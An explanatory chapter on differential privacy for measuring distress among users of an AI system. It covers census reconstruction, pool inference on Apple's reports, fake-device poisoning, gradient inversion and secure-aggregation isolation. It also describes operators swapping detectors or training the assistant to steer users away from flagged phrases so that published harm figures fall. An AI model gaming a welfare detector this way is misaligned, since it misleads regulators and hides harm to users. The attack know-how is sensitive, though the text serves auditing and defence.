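Adding noise to each count prevents a manager from reliably working out one employee's answer by subtraction. With Laplace noise at ε = 1 in each count, the noise in the difference between two counts has a standard deviation of 2 people. A manager who initially thought either answer equally likely would guess correctly about 62% of the time. Even a manager who already knew every other employee's answer would be right only about 70% of the time. But averaging the answers to a repeated question would soon remove the noise, so the operator has to count every question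 against the employees' privacy budgets.

### Recovering a whole dataset from totals

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an attacker who gets accurate enough answers about enough random groups can recover nearly everyone's data, even without carefully chosen pairs of questions.

Suppose A, B, C and D each have a secret answer of 0 or 1, and the operator releases three totals:

- A, B and C add up to 2.
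- A, C and D add up to 2.
- B, C and D add up to 1.

The first two totals match, so B and D must have the same answer. If both were 1, the third total would be at least 2, but it is 1, so both are 0. C is therefore 1, and so is A. The totals reveal all four answers even though each question covered only three people. If each total could be wrong by 1, 11 of the 16 possible combinations would still fit.

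An error of 1 is large for four people but offers little protection in a large population. Suppose an operator reports how many people are in distress in every possible group of users, each time with an error of at most E people. The attacker looks for any list of names that fits all the answers to within E. Some people in distress may be missing from this list. The true count for that group is its full size, while the count according to the list is zero. Both counts must be within E of the operator's answer, so the group can have at most 2E members. By the same argument, the list can wrongly include at most 2E people. In the running example, with E = 1,000, the attacker's list would contain at least 13,000 of the 15,000 users in distress and at most 2,000 wrong names.

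No operator could answer that many questions. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that for n people, somewhat more than n random questions are enough if the errors are well below √n, and that a computer can find the solution efficiently. The square root comes from chance differences between groups. If a guess at the data is wrong about 1,000 of 10,000 people, its total for a random group will typically differ from the true total by about 16 or more. If the errors in the answers are smaller than that, each question is likely to rule the guess out. After enough questions, only guesses very close to the truth remain.

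An operator therefore has to add a lot of noise or answer few questions. Differential privacy enforces this tradeoff. With Gaussian noise, a total ε of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, a single count needs noise of about 6.5 people. If the operator answered 10,000 questions about 10,000 people under the same budget, each answer would need noise of about 650 people, well above √10,000 = 100.

### The reconstruction of the US census

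The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census about 309 million people, or nearly 500 per person. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), many of whom worked for the Bureau, tested whether an outsider could turn the published tables back into individual records. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild each person's census block (the smallest area in the census), sex, age, race and ethnicity.

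Three tables together are enough to show that one block in South Dakota has only one resident, a non-Hispanic white man aged 25 to 29. For larger blocks, the team treated each published number as an equation that the hidden records had to satisfy, and used software to find records that fit.

They also calculated how much two sets of records could differ while both matching the tables. If ages above 21 are grouped into ranges, only one set of records matches the tables in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker can confirm this using only public data.

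The rebuilt records contain no names. To add them, an attacker needs to match the records to another source that lists people's names, addresses, sexes and ages. The attacker can then learn those people's race and ethnicity from the census. The table covers the 3.4 million people most exposed to this attack. Each lived in a block with only one possible reconstruction, was not of the most common race and ethnicity there, and was the only person of their sex and age group on the block. The figures are for an attacker whose other source is accurate.

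| What the attacker uses | People matched to a record | Race and ethnicity correct |
|---|---|---|
| Published 2010 tables | 2.4 million | 95% |
| The most common answer on the block | 2.4 million | 2.5% |
| A random guess in proportion to the block's population | 2.4 million | 20% |
| Tables made after swapping 50% of households between places | 2.0 million | 78% |
| Tables made with the 2020 census's DP system | 0.7 million | 22% |

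The Census Bureau had already swapped some households in the 2010 data, which explains why 5% of the matches were wrong. In the test, only differential privacy reduced the attacker's accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. But its formal guarantee is very weak, because the Bureau set ε at 19.61 for its first detailed 2020 release alone, which allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of more than 300 million.

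The Bureau had earlier claimed to have re-identified 179 million people. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each gives people different identities. Abowd and colleagues later answered this objection for 97 million people by calculating that only one reconstruction fits the blocks where they live. More than one fits the blocks where over 210 million others live, although at most a fifth of all records could differ between two reconstructions.

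Other critics argued that the attack was no better than guessing, and on national averages they were right. When the attacker used commercial data from around 2010, the reconstruction gave the correct race and ethnicity for 41% of matched people, while guessing the most common answer on each block was correct for 46%. But the reconstruction is usually right about people who differ from their neighbours, for whom that guess almost always fails. This comparison matters more for a study of distress, because 99.85% of users are not in distress and the people with something to hide are nearly all exceptions. Still, the practical danger in 2010 was smaller than the table suggests. With the commercial data, the attacker could match only 587,000 of the most exposed people, again with 95% accuracy.

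A US government order has since barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using statistical noise to protect privacy, Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. Officials conceded that the rule will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that the lost data could include figures on minorities.

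### Learning preferences from repeated local reports

Under local DP, the main danger is that the operator collects many reports from the same person. Apple did not at first reveal how much privacy budget its system used. Tang, Korolova and colleagues found out by decompiling the software, watching it run and changing its settings (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

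Each item that a Mac sent had an ε of 1 or 2, which is within the usual range, but the system allowed several items a day. Its total daily ε allowance was 16: 4 for new words, 10 for links to content inside apps, 1 for emoji and 1 for searches. The links feature was not yet active on Macs, so the maximum was 6 a day there and 14 on iPhones. The system added a new allowance each day and carried over any unused part. Over a year, the permitted total was 5,840 under basic composition. A test version of the next iPhone software raised the daily limit by at least 29.

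Apple disputed the findings and said its system gave far more protection than the researchers acknowledged. Its best argument is that it removes identifiers when reports arrive, but users have to trust Apple to do this.

Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues (2023), in *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy*, tested what an operator could learn if it kept each person's reports together. They used the settings in Apple's published description, with one report a day at ε = 4 for emoji and ε = 8 for websites. The attacker divides the possible items into pools, such as emoji grouped by skin tone or news sites grouped by political leaning. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate which pool the person chooses from most often, without trying to work out what any single report originally contained.

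For emoji, the attacker had to choose among six skin tones. In simulations of 150,000 users, an attacker who knew roughly how popular each emoji was guessed correctly for 29% of users after a week and 64% after six months. The attack also estimates how likely each guess is to be right, so the attacker can select the easiest targets. After 90 days, the guesses were all correct for the 5% of users with the highest estimates. On real emoji histories from about 18,000 Twitter users, the attack was right for 82.5% of the most predictable fifth after 180 reports.

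The next table shows the results of the attack on political leaning after 180 daily reports. The score is the attacker's average accuracy across every level of selectivity, from guessing about everyone to guessing only about the easiest targets. Random guessing among the five pools would score 0.20. The last column shows the average error in the estimated popularity of the more popular websites when the operator collects 100 million reports.

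| ε per report | Attacker's score | Error in the operator's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 1,850% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 175% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 40% |
| 8 | 0.97 | 19% |

Without any noise, the score would be 0.99, so Apple's setting of ε = 8 gave users little protection against this attack. With ε = 0.1, the attack did no better than chance, but the estimates were useless. Over 180 reports, even that setting adds up to a total ε of 18, which guarantees almost no privacy, so a different attack might do better.

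A welfare study would be vulnerable in the same way if each device reported daily which subject its user had discussed. Someone worried about money might ask about rent one day and loans the next, and an attacker could put both subjects in one pool. Storing and reusing noisy answers would help when the answers rarely change, and shuffling would stop the operator from linking reports unless the operator colluded with the shuffler. A firm limit on the number of reports is the most reliable defence, but it makes trends harder to measure.

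### Isolating one person inside a secure total

Secure aggregation hides a report by adding it to others, so it gives no protection if the server already has all the others. If a protocol requires at least 10,000 devices, a malicious server can create 9,999 fake devices that all answer 0 and include one real user. The total is then that user's answer, which the server gets without breaking the cryptography.

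Distributed DP doesn't help by itself, because the fake devices can leave out their share of the noise and a single real device almost always adds none. Shuffling also fails, because when every other report is fake, only the noise from the victim's own device protects them.

The problem is solved if a party other than the server adds the full noise, such as an honest second server or sealed hardware. At ε = 1, an attacker who started with a 50% suspicion could then become at most 73% confident, even if every other participant were fake. The user still has to trust the party that adds the noise.

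Each device could also add moderate noise as a backup. Local noise at ε = 4 would add an error of about 440 people to the national count, compared with the sampling error of 122. If every other safeguard failed, someone who started from the population rate of distress could become at most 7.6% confident that a particular user was in distress.

A malicious server can also isolate one person's update without using fake devices. In 2022 Dario Pasquini, Danilo Francati and Giuseppe Ateniese described how to do this when devices train a shared AI model. The server sends the victim a normal model and everyone else an altered one. Many models contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative, and the server alters the model so that these units always output zero. Small adjustments to the units then have no effect on the model's errors, so the devices calculate updates of zero for that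 part of the model. The sum of all the updates for that part is therefore the victim's update alone, however many other people take part.

In a survey, the server could do the same by sending everyone else a question whose answer is always 0. Devices can prevent this by including a fingerprint of the question or model when they generate their masks. If two devices received different versions, their masks wouldn't cancel and the server would get a meaningless total. This check needs no noise, but it only ensures that everyone receives the same version. A server could still give everyone the same malicious model, or group one real user with fake devices.

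### Working backwards from a model update

A model update can contain millions of numbers calculated from a person's data, so it may reveal far more than a yes/no answer would. Gradient inversion is an attack that reconstructs the data from the update.

In the simplest case, a model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and adds a constant called the bias. Suppose one user's inputs are 5 hours of sleep, 12 late-night messages and 0 meetings with friends. If training on these inputs adjusts the bias by 0.2, it adjusts each weight by 0.2 times its input, which gives 1.0, 2.4 and 0. Anyone who sees the update can divide the weight adjustments by the bias adjustment to recover 5, 12 and 0.

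Larger models and batches of several examples mix the inputs together. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed that an attacker could still recover images and text by starting with random data, calculating the update those data would produce, and changing the data until that update matched the one the device sent. By 2024, the DAGER method could recover up to 128 pieces of text almost perfectly from a single update to a language model. Such results usually depend on the attacker seeing one device's update without noise. The attack becomes harder if the device takes several training steps before reporting, or if the server sees only a sum of updates. But Chen and colleagues note that even sums can leak sensitive information. If the server isolates one user, it also gets that user's update alone.

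A dishonest server can also design the model to detect whether a device holds a particular record. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) study such an attack in *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models*. The server adds two layers that respond only to inputs very close to that record. One particular number in the update is then nonzero if the record is present and zero otherwise.

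Local noise stops this attack only if it is likely to change the record. By the paper's formula, if a device holds 100 records out of 10,000 possible ones, and the noise changes a record only 10% of the time, the attacker will be right at least 95% of the time. With the many-category version of randomized response, noise that weak corresponds to an ε of about 11.4. An ε of 1 for the whole record would again limit an attacker who started from even odds to being right 73% of the time. But in tests on image models, Nguyen and colleagues found that the noise needed to stop the attack made the models much less useful.

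Training inside sealed hardware hides the updates from the server, so an attacker would have to exploit a side channel or another hardware flaw to see them. The finished model can still reveal personal data, so it needs its own DP guarantee. A welfare study can avoid most of this risk by collecting counts from devices instead of model updates.

### Alice and the 83rd percentile

Software settings can leak data too. Google's sealed hardware estimates an 83rd percentile to set a limit on how much each upload may contribute. Cheu and colleagues explain how calculating that percentile exactly could leak data.

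Suppose Alice's upload is either in the category "normal" alone or in both "normal" and "embarrassing". The attacker mixes it with 82 fake uploads that are each in one category and 17 that are each in two. When the system sorts the 100 uploads by their number of categories, Alice's is the 83rd. A percentile of 1 at that position means her upload is only in "normal", and a percentile of 2 means it is in both.

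Hiding the percentile wouldn't be enough, because the system uses it to set the amount of noise. At ε = 1, the Laplace noise would have a scale of 1 if Alice were in one category and 2 if she were in both. The attacker can subtract what the fake uploads contributed to see the noise. With one noisy total, the attacker could tell the two cases apart about 63% of the time. With 20 totals from categories that no upload used, this would rise to about 94%.

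The defence is to estimate the percentile with differential privacy, as Google does. At ε = 1, the same 73% limit applies, and fake uploads can't get around it. The CLIOPATRA attack, by contrast, used planted conversations to exploit Clio's minimum group size.

### What a true finding reveals about a person

As the smoking and lung cancer example showed, differential privacy doesn't protect people from true findings about groups they belong to. Abowd and colleagues cite Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of the 20,463 residents identified as white in the 2020 census. Anyone who knows that Jane Doe lives there can infer with about 97% confidence that she is white. The inference would be just as strong if she had never filled in the census form, so it doesn't breach the confidentiality of her answers.

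Similar inferences about welfare could do more harm. Suppose a study of 10,000 people who message their assistant after 3 a.m. on most nights finds that 30% are in serious distress. One person's answer can change that figure by at most 0.01 percentage points. But a flatmate who notices someone typing at that hour could go from believing that person is very unlikely to be in serious distress to believing there's a 30% chance. Lowering ε would prevent this only if it added enough noise to hide the finding.

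More precise findings make such inferences stronger. To narrow the bounds on how many people an assistant harms, an analyst needs a rule that predicts who would do badly with it or without it. Every device has to receive the rule to sort its user, so the operator can't realistically keep it secret. An employer or insurer with similar information about someone could then apply the rule to that person. The operator could make the rule harder for outsiders to use by restricting it to information held only on the device, such as the content of private conversations, but an app with access to the same data could still apply it. For further protection, people would have to rely on laws that limit how employers and insurers use such predictions.

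## False reports and measures that outsiders cannot check

The methods that stop an operator from reading individual reports also stop it from spotting fake ones. A company running an ordinary survey could notice 10,000 identical answers from one address and delete them, but it cannot do this if its server receives only a total. Several parties might want to change a published figure on distress. A rival might want it higher, for example, and the assistant's maker would probably want it lower.

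### Fake devices under local DP

Local DP increases the effect of false reports because the analyst must scale up the answers to undo the noise. In the running example at ε = 1, the analyst subtracts 0.269 from the share of "yes" reports and divides the result by 0.462. Each "yes" therefore adds (1 − 0.269)/0.462 = 1.58 people to the estimated count, and each "no" subtracts 0.58. Honest devices send a mix of the two, so their contributions average out to the true count, but a fake device can send "yes" every time.

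Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million devices, or 0.1%, are fake. On average, the estimate is

99.9% × 0.15% + 0.1% × 1.58 = 0.31%.

The fake devices added 0.16 percentage points to the measured prevalence, more than doubling it. The table shows how much error the same 10,000 devices cause at different values of ε.

| Privacy model | People added by a fake "yes" | People subtracted by a fake "no" | Estimate if all fakes send "yes" | Estimate if all fakes send "no" |
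|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local DP, ε = 0.1 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 1.20% | −0.80% |
| Local DP, ε = 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.40% | 0.00% |
| Local DP, ε = 1 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.31% | 0.09% |
| Local DP, ε = 4 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| Secure total | 1 | 0 | 0.25% | 0.15% |

Hiding a harm is much easier under local DP than with a secure total. At ε = 1, about 26,000 fake devices that always send "no" would reduce the local DP estimate to zero. With a secure total, an attacker would need 10 million just to halve it.

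Fake accounts are cheap. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) quoted underground prices of $0.03 to $0.50 for a phone-verified Google account. At those prices, 10,000 accounts would cost $300 to $5,000.

### Why better estimators do not help

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that every local method that collects a single round of reports has this weakness. Because each report depends only slightly on the user's true answer, the analyst has to draw big conclusions from small changes in the reports, and an attacker can produce small changes with few devices. If m of n devices are fake and ε is small, the error on a yes/no question is at least of order

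1/(ε√n) + m/(εn).

The first term is the usual noise of local DP. The second is 1/ε times the error the same attackers could cause by lying in a survey without privacy protection.

The proof has two steps. Anyone can reproduce the reports of any local method for a yes/no question by running randomized response and processing the result, so an attack on randomized response works against every such method. Cheu, Smith and Ullman then compare a population containing fake devices that always say "yes" with an honest population in which the condition is more common. The two populations produce reports so similar that no estimator can reliably tell which population it is measuring.

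Questions with many categories are more vulnerable. With d categories, attackers can distort the distribution roughly √d/ε times as much as they could by only lying about their answers. For 100 categories at ε = 1, that is about ten times, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Cao and colleagues showed how to target such an attack at chosen categories. If devices send a separate noisy yes or no for every category, one fake report can include a yes for ten of them. With optimized local hashing, the attacker can search for a sorting rule that puts all ten in the same group, so that one report counts toward all ten. In tests where 5% of users were fake, the attack pushed ten randomly chosen categories into the top 15. When the attacker promoted ten categories, the server could detect almost all the fake reports that used separate yes-or-no answers. With hashing, the ten categories' estimated shares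 still rose by a total of 0.43 after the server removed suspected fakes and rescaled the results.

In *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues raised the F1 score for detecting fake users from about 0.3 to about 0.8 in most tests of this attack. But they acknowledge that an attacker who starts with a false answer and then follows the protocol looks just like an honest user.

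### Proving that a report follows the rules

Secure aggregation has a different problem. The server can't check that each device contributes 0 or 1, as it is supposed to. In Prio, a device could split 50,000 between the two servers instead of 1. IETF's *VDAF* (2026), the draft specification for Prio's successors, notes that the pieces of a valid number and an invalid one look the same. One phone sending 50,000 could therefore more than quadruple the distress count.

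The remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A simple version for two servers relies on the fact that, in arithmetic modulo a prime number, x² = x only if x is 0 or 1.

1. The device draws a random line whose height at position 1 is its answer, x. It squares the line's height at every position, which gives a parabola.
2. It splits the numbers that define the line and the parabola between the servers.
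3. The servers pick a random position other than 1 and combine their pieces to find both heights there. If the parabola's height is the square of the line's, the device almost certainly squared the line correctly, because two different parabolas meet at no more than two points.
4. The servers combine their pieces of the difference between the two heights at position 1. The difference is zero only if x² = x.

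The servers learn that x is 0 or 1, but they cannot tell which because the line's height at any other position is random. Similar proofs can enforce a contribution bound, such as 300 minutes. *TAPAS* (2026) includes such proofs in a two-server protocol, and *Armadillo* (2025) validates inputs with a single server.

Under local DP, a device has to prove that it added its noise honestly. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (Sun, Imola and He, 2026) describes a protocol for this that takes less than half a second per device. The device first commits to its answer and some random numbers, so that it cannot change them later. The server then sends its own random numbers. The device combines both sets to randomise its answer, and proves that it used the values it committed to. The device has to commit first because, if it already knew the server's numbers,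 it could try different random numbers until it got the report it wanted.

The device can still see its report and decide not to send it. In the running example, all 10,000 fake devices could claim distress and send only the 73% of reports that came out as "yes". This would add about 11,600 people to the count, compared with 15,800 if the devices could send anything. For a yes/no question, the proofs never cut the damage by more than half. They help more with k categories, where they cut it by a factor of about √k for some methods. An earlier design prevents selective sending by hiding the report from the device, but it needs more than 20 minutes of computation on each side.

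Some shuffle protocols let devices send extra messages as noise, which an attacker can abuse by sending a huge number of anonymous messages. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP*, divide users into groups, then halve each group repeatedly. If a group's total differs too much from the sum of its halves, the analyst uses the halves instead. In *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026), devices add no noise, so attackers can only lie about their answers.

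### Lies that follow the rules

None of these proofs stops a device from falsely claiming distress. The other defences mostly make it harder to control many devices.

Device attestation uses secure hardware in a phone to certify that a report came from the genuine app. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) combines attestation with proofs that the noise was generated honestly. An attacker would then need real phones, and 10,000 of them at $100 each would cost $1 million. But the attacker could still type messages about despair into each phone, and the genuine detector would flag them. Attestation may also exclude people with old or modified phones, making the sample less representative.

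A server can use blind signatures to limit each phone to one report a week without identifying anyone. It signs one token for each phone without seeing the token, and later accepts each token only once. Someone with many phones can still send many reports.

Robust estimators, such as an average that ignores the most extreme 1% of values, can't remove a false "yes" because it is identical to a true one. When the measure is minutes of late-night use, they would discard the heaviest users' reports along with the false ones.

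Experiments are especially easy to manipulate. In the experiment with 238,000 users per version, the analyst expected the new version to have 71 fewer people in distress. If an attacker had about 142 fake devices, about 71 of them would get the new version. If those devices reported distress and the rest did not, the new version's apparent benefit would disappear.

If the operator can limit the number of fake devices, it can publish a range for the true prevalence. If at most 0.1% of devices are fake, a measured prevalence of 0.15% from a secure total would mean a true prevalence between 0.05% and 0.15%. Under local DP at ε = 1, the same measured prevalence would give a range of 0 to 0.21%, before allowing for noise.

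### An operator that chooses its own noise

The operator can also cheat. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) points out that a dishonest publisher can change a figure and blame the noise added to protect privacy. No one can ask it to reveal the noise, because that would undo the protection. *Trust but Verify* (2021) raises the same concern about a data holder that answers an authority's queries.

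This excuse is most believable for small groups. Suppose a region has 150 people in distress, and its weekly figures share a yearly privacy budget of ε = 1 under basic composition. The operator could publish a false count of zero, and correctly added noise would produce a figure that low about 3% of the time.

Biswas and Cormode's solution generates the noise from coin tosses. The operator commits to a list of secret tosses, and a public random process then decides which ones to reverse. This keeps the results hidden from the public without letting the operator choose them. The number of heads supplies the noise, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the operator added it correctly. By their formula, ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁹ requires about 2,100 tosses and gives noise with a standard deviation of 23 people, well below the national sampling error of 122.

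### Verified privacy without verified measurement

In Google's sealed hardware, a program that outsiders can inspect adds the noise, so the operator can't choose the noise. But the access policy doesn't specify what the program counts. In the system Cheu and colleagues describe, the operator supplies the language model's weights and prompt only when the program runs. Daly and colleagues present this secrecy as a feature of their 2026 system, which lets a company keep its processing of each user's data proprietary.

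In a welfare study, that hidden step determines what counts as harm. Suppose a company's detector catches 80% of the 15,000 users in distress and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else, which produces about 13,000 flags in total. The company then releases a new version of the assistant, and the number of users in distress doubles to 30,000. At the same time, it switches to a detector that catches only 20% of them. The number of flags falls to about 7,000, and the company can publish this 46% drop with a valid proof of privacy.

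A company could also divide its users into ten random groups, run a different detector on each, and publish only the lowest rate. Or it could add fake uploads. Adding ten million that show no distress to ten million real ones would halve the measured prevalence. Cheu and colleagues say their system doesn't prevent fake uploads, although differential privacy still protects the real users.

Outsiders also can't fully check the figures that AI companies now publish from their own logs, so Google's design doesn't create this problem. But readers may mistake a proof of privacy for evidence that a figure is accurate.

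### What would make a figure checkable

The most direct remedy is to publish the detector, including its weights, prompt and threshold. A company unwilling to do that could put a fingerprint of all three in the access policy. Outsiders would then know whenever the detector changed, and an auditor could examine the same detector under a confidentiality agreement.

An independent body could also measure the detector's error rates on its own volunteers, using clinical interviews. If the company allowed it, the auditor could run test conversations through the sealed program without seeing the detector. With 1,000 conversations that clinicians had judged to show distress, the auditor could measure sensitivity with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The noise at ε = 1 would add only about 0.1 points. But scripted conversations may be easier to classify than real ones, so they couldn't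 replace the volunteers.

Preregistration would make it harder for a company to release only the results it likes. Before collecting data, the company would publish its question, detector, population and dates, and promise to release the result whatever it was. Google's transparency log could hold the plan, because phones already upload data only after the access policy is in the log. Outsiders could then see if the company failed to release a promised result.

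There are reasonable arguments for keeping a detector secret. An attacker who knew exactly what it flagged could write convincing fake conversations, and people who feared the consequences of being flagged could avoid certain words. A good detector may also be expensive to develop.

But secrecy doesn't stop the assistant's maker from gaming its own detector. The maker could train the assistant to steer users away from phrases that trigger a flag, which would lower the count without helping anyone. An outside body could prevent this by keeping its own detector secret from the maker. Google's training system would have to change to support this, because Daly and colleagues say information loaded when the program runs is not encrypted.

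Regulation has begun to require figures of this kind. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. As signed, it requires operators to report annually, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. It also requires them to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods, but not to have their detectors independently tested. A company whose detector missed most people at risk would make fewer referrals, and readers could mistake its low number for a sign of safety.
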